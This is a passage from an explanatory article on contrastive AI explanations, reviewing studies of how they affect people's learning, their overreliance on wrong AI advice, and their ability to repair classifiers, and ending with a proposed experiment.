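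To find this difference, the software scored both exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, using weights learned from an expert's choices. It then subtracted one set of scores from the other, as in the comparison of "wolf" with "husky", and GPT-4 turned the result into text. The software predicted the foil using a second set of weights, learned from ordinary people's choices.

Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of support, then five more alone. The table shows how many of the last five they got right, adjusted for their scores on the first five, and how often they followed the AI's wrong suggestions.

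| Support for the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, without AI | Followed wrong suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, shown afterwards | 43% | 59% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted choice scored significantly higher on a test right after the task than those who saw ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). The gain was about 0.4 of a question out of five, and the researchers did not test people again later. Whether predicting the choice well caused the gain is less clear, because the advantage over a contrast with a random choice was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). While people had the AI's help, their accuracy was similar with all these explanations, at 56% for the predicted contrast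 and 58% for the ordinary explanation.

These comparisons correct the person, while error diagnosis uses comparisons to help correct the model. When the AI was right, the explanation compared its answer with a common human mistake. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the most likely human mistake, and the explanation compared that with the next most likely one, so neither option was correct. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would notice an AI's error if the explanation compared it with the right answer.

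How competent participants felt was unrelated to how much they had improved, and those who enjoyed the task more had learned very slightly less (r = −0.09). A designer who chose explanations based on these ratings could easily choose the wrong ones.

### Following wrong advice

Buçinca and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people who received AI recommendations with explanations followed incorrect advice too often, and they found the same in their own experiment. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people with its help got 14% right, and people without it got 29% right. Choosing at random among the seven exercises would also give about 14%.

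It is unclear how much of this harm came from the explanations. Every group with AI support saw both a suggestion and an explanation, so people might have followed the suggestions just as often without the explanations. Explanations can also have the opposite effect, as when LIME's explanations made students trust the husky classifier less. However, those explanations revealed a general fault in the classifier, whereas each exercise explanation supported a single answer.

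Earlier research found that having people decide before they see the AI's advice reduces overreliance, although people tend to dislike it. Deciding first made no difference when the explanation criticised the person's own choice, perhaps because a direct argument against that choice was more persuasive than a general defence of the AI's. Giving people a second opinion has also reduced overreliance in some situations.

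Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which a language model gave evidence for and against each claim, and people relied less on its wrong verdicts. There were only two possible verdicts, so the comparison always included the right one. This may explain why comparisons helped there but not in the exercise study, where neither option was correct when the AI was wrong. To help users catch an error, a comparison has to include a foil that might be right and the best evidence for it.

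### Repairing the model

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveys ways to repair language-processing models using people's responses to explanations. In one early example, another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people without machine learning expertise tried to improve the original newsgroup classifier. Ten people each saw ten documents with explanations and marked words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers removed those words and trained a new classifier for each person. Five new people then repeated the process on each of these 10 classifiers, and five more did so on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers in the last round.

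The classifiers became more accurate on the web pages, which the participants had never seen. Each round took a participant 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under 11 minutes. Participants removed more words, and the classifiers improved more, when software selected documents that covered many important features than when it picked documents at random. With documents chosen for coverage, participants removed an average of 200 words along each path, and at least half of the participants had chosen 174 of those words.

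This experiment had people repair the classifier, which is a stricter test than asking them to recommend a model or name a cause. But the case was easy, because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, and deleting a word is simple. Deleting features wouldn't help a classifier that had never learned to tell a husky's ears from a wolf's. The experiment also had no comparison group that chose which words to delete without seeing explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a different study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still missed serious problems in it. That suggests the explanations helped, but the two studies weren't designed to be compared.

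Some newer studies measure repair. Ma and colleagues edited failed agent runs and replayed them in 2025, and Luo and colleagues rewrote influential training examples in 2026. Both studies show that locating a suspected cause can guide a correction, but neither tests whether developers repair a model better after reading an explanation.

### Contrastive explanations against the right answer alone

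No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared repairs by people who saw a contrastive explanation with repairs by people who saw only the right answer. The right answer is already informative, so an explanation should be judged by what it adds. In the husky study, almost half of the students thought of snow before they saw any explanation. In the study by Delaney and colleagues, students corrected misclassified digits knowing only the network's answer and the right one.

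Researchers could test whether these explanations help by giving developers a classifier with a planted fault and a set of its errors. One group would see only the predicted and expected labels, another would also see ordinary heat-maps, and a third would see heat-maps of the logit difference. Each developer would name the cause and choose new training photographs. The researchers would then retrain the classifier and test it on photographs nobody in the experiment had seen, including some it had originally labelled correctly, to check whether the repair caused new errors. They should also plant a few wrong gold labels among the errors, to see whether a convincing comparison makes developers less likely to question the label.
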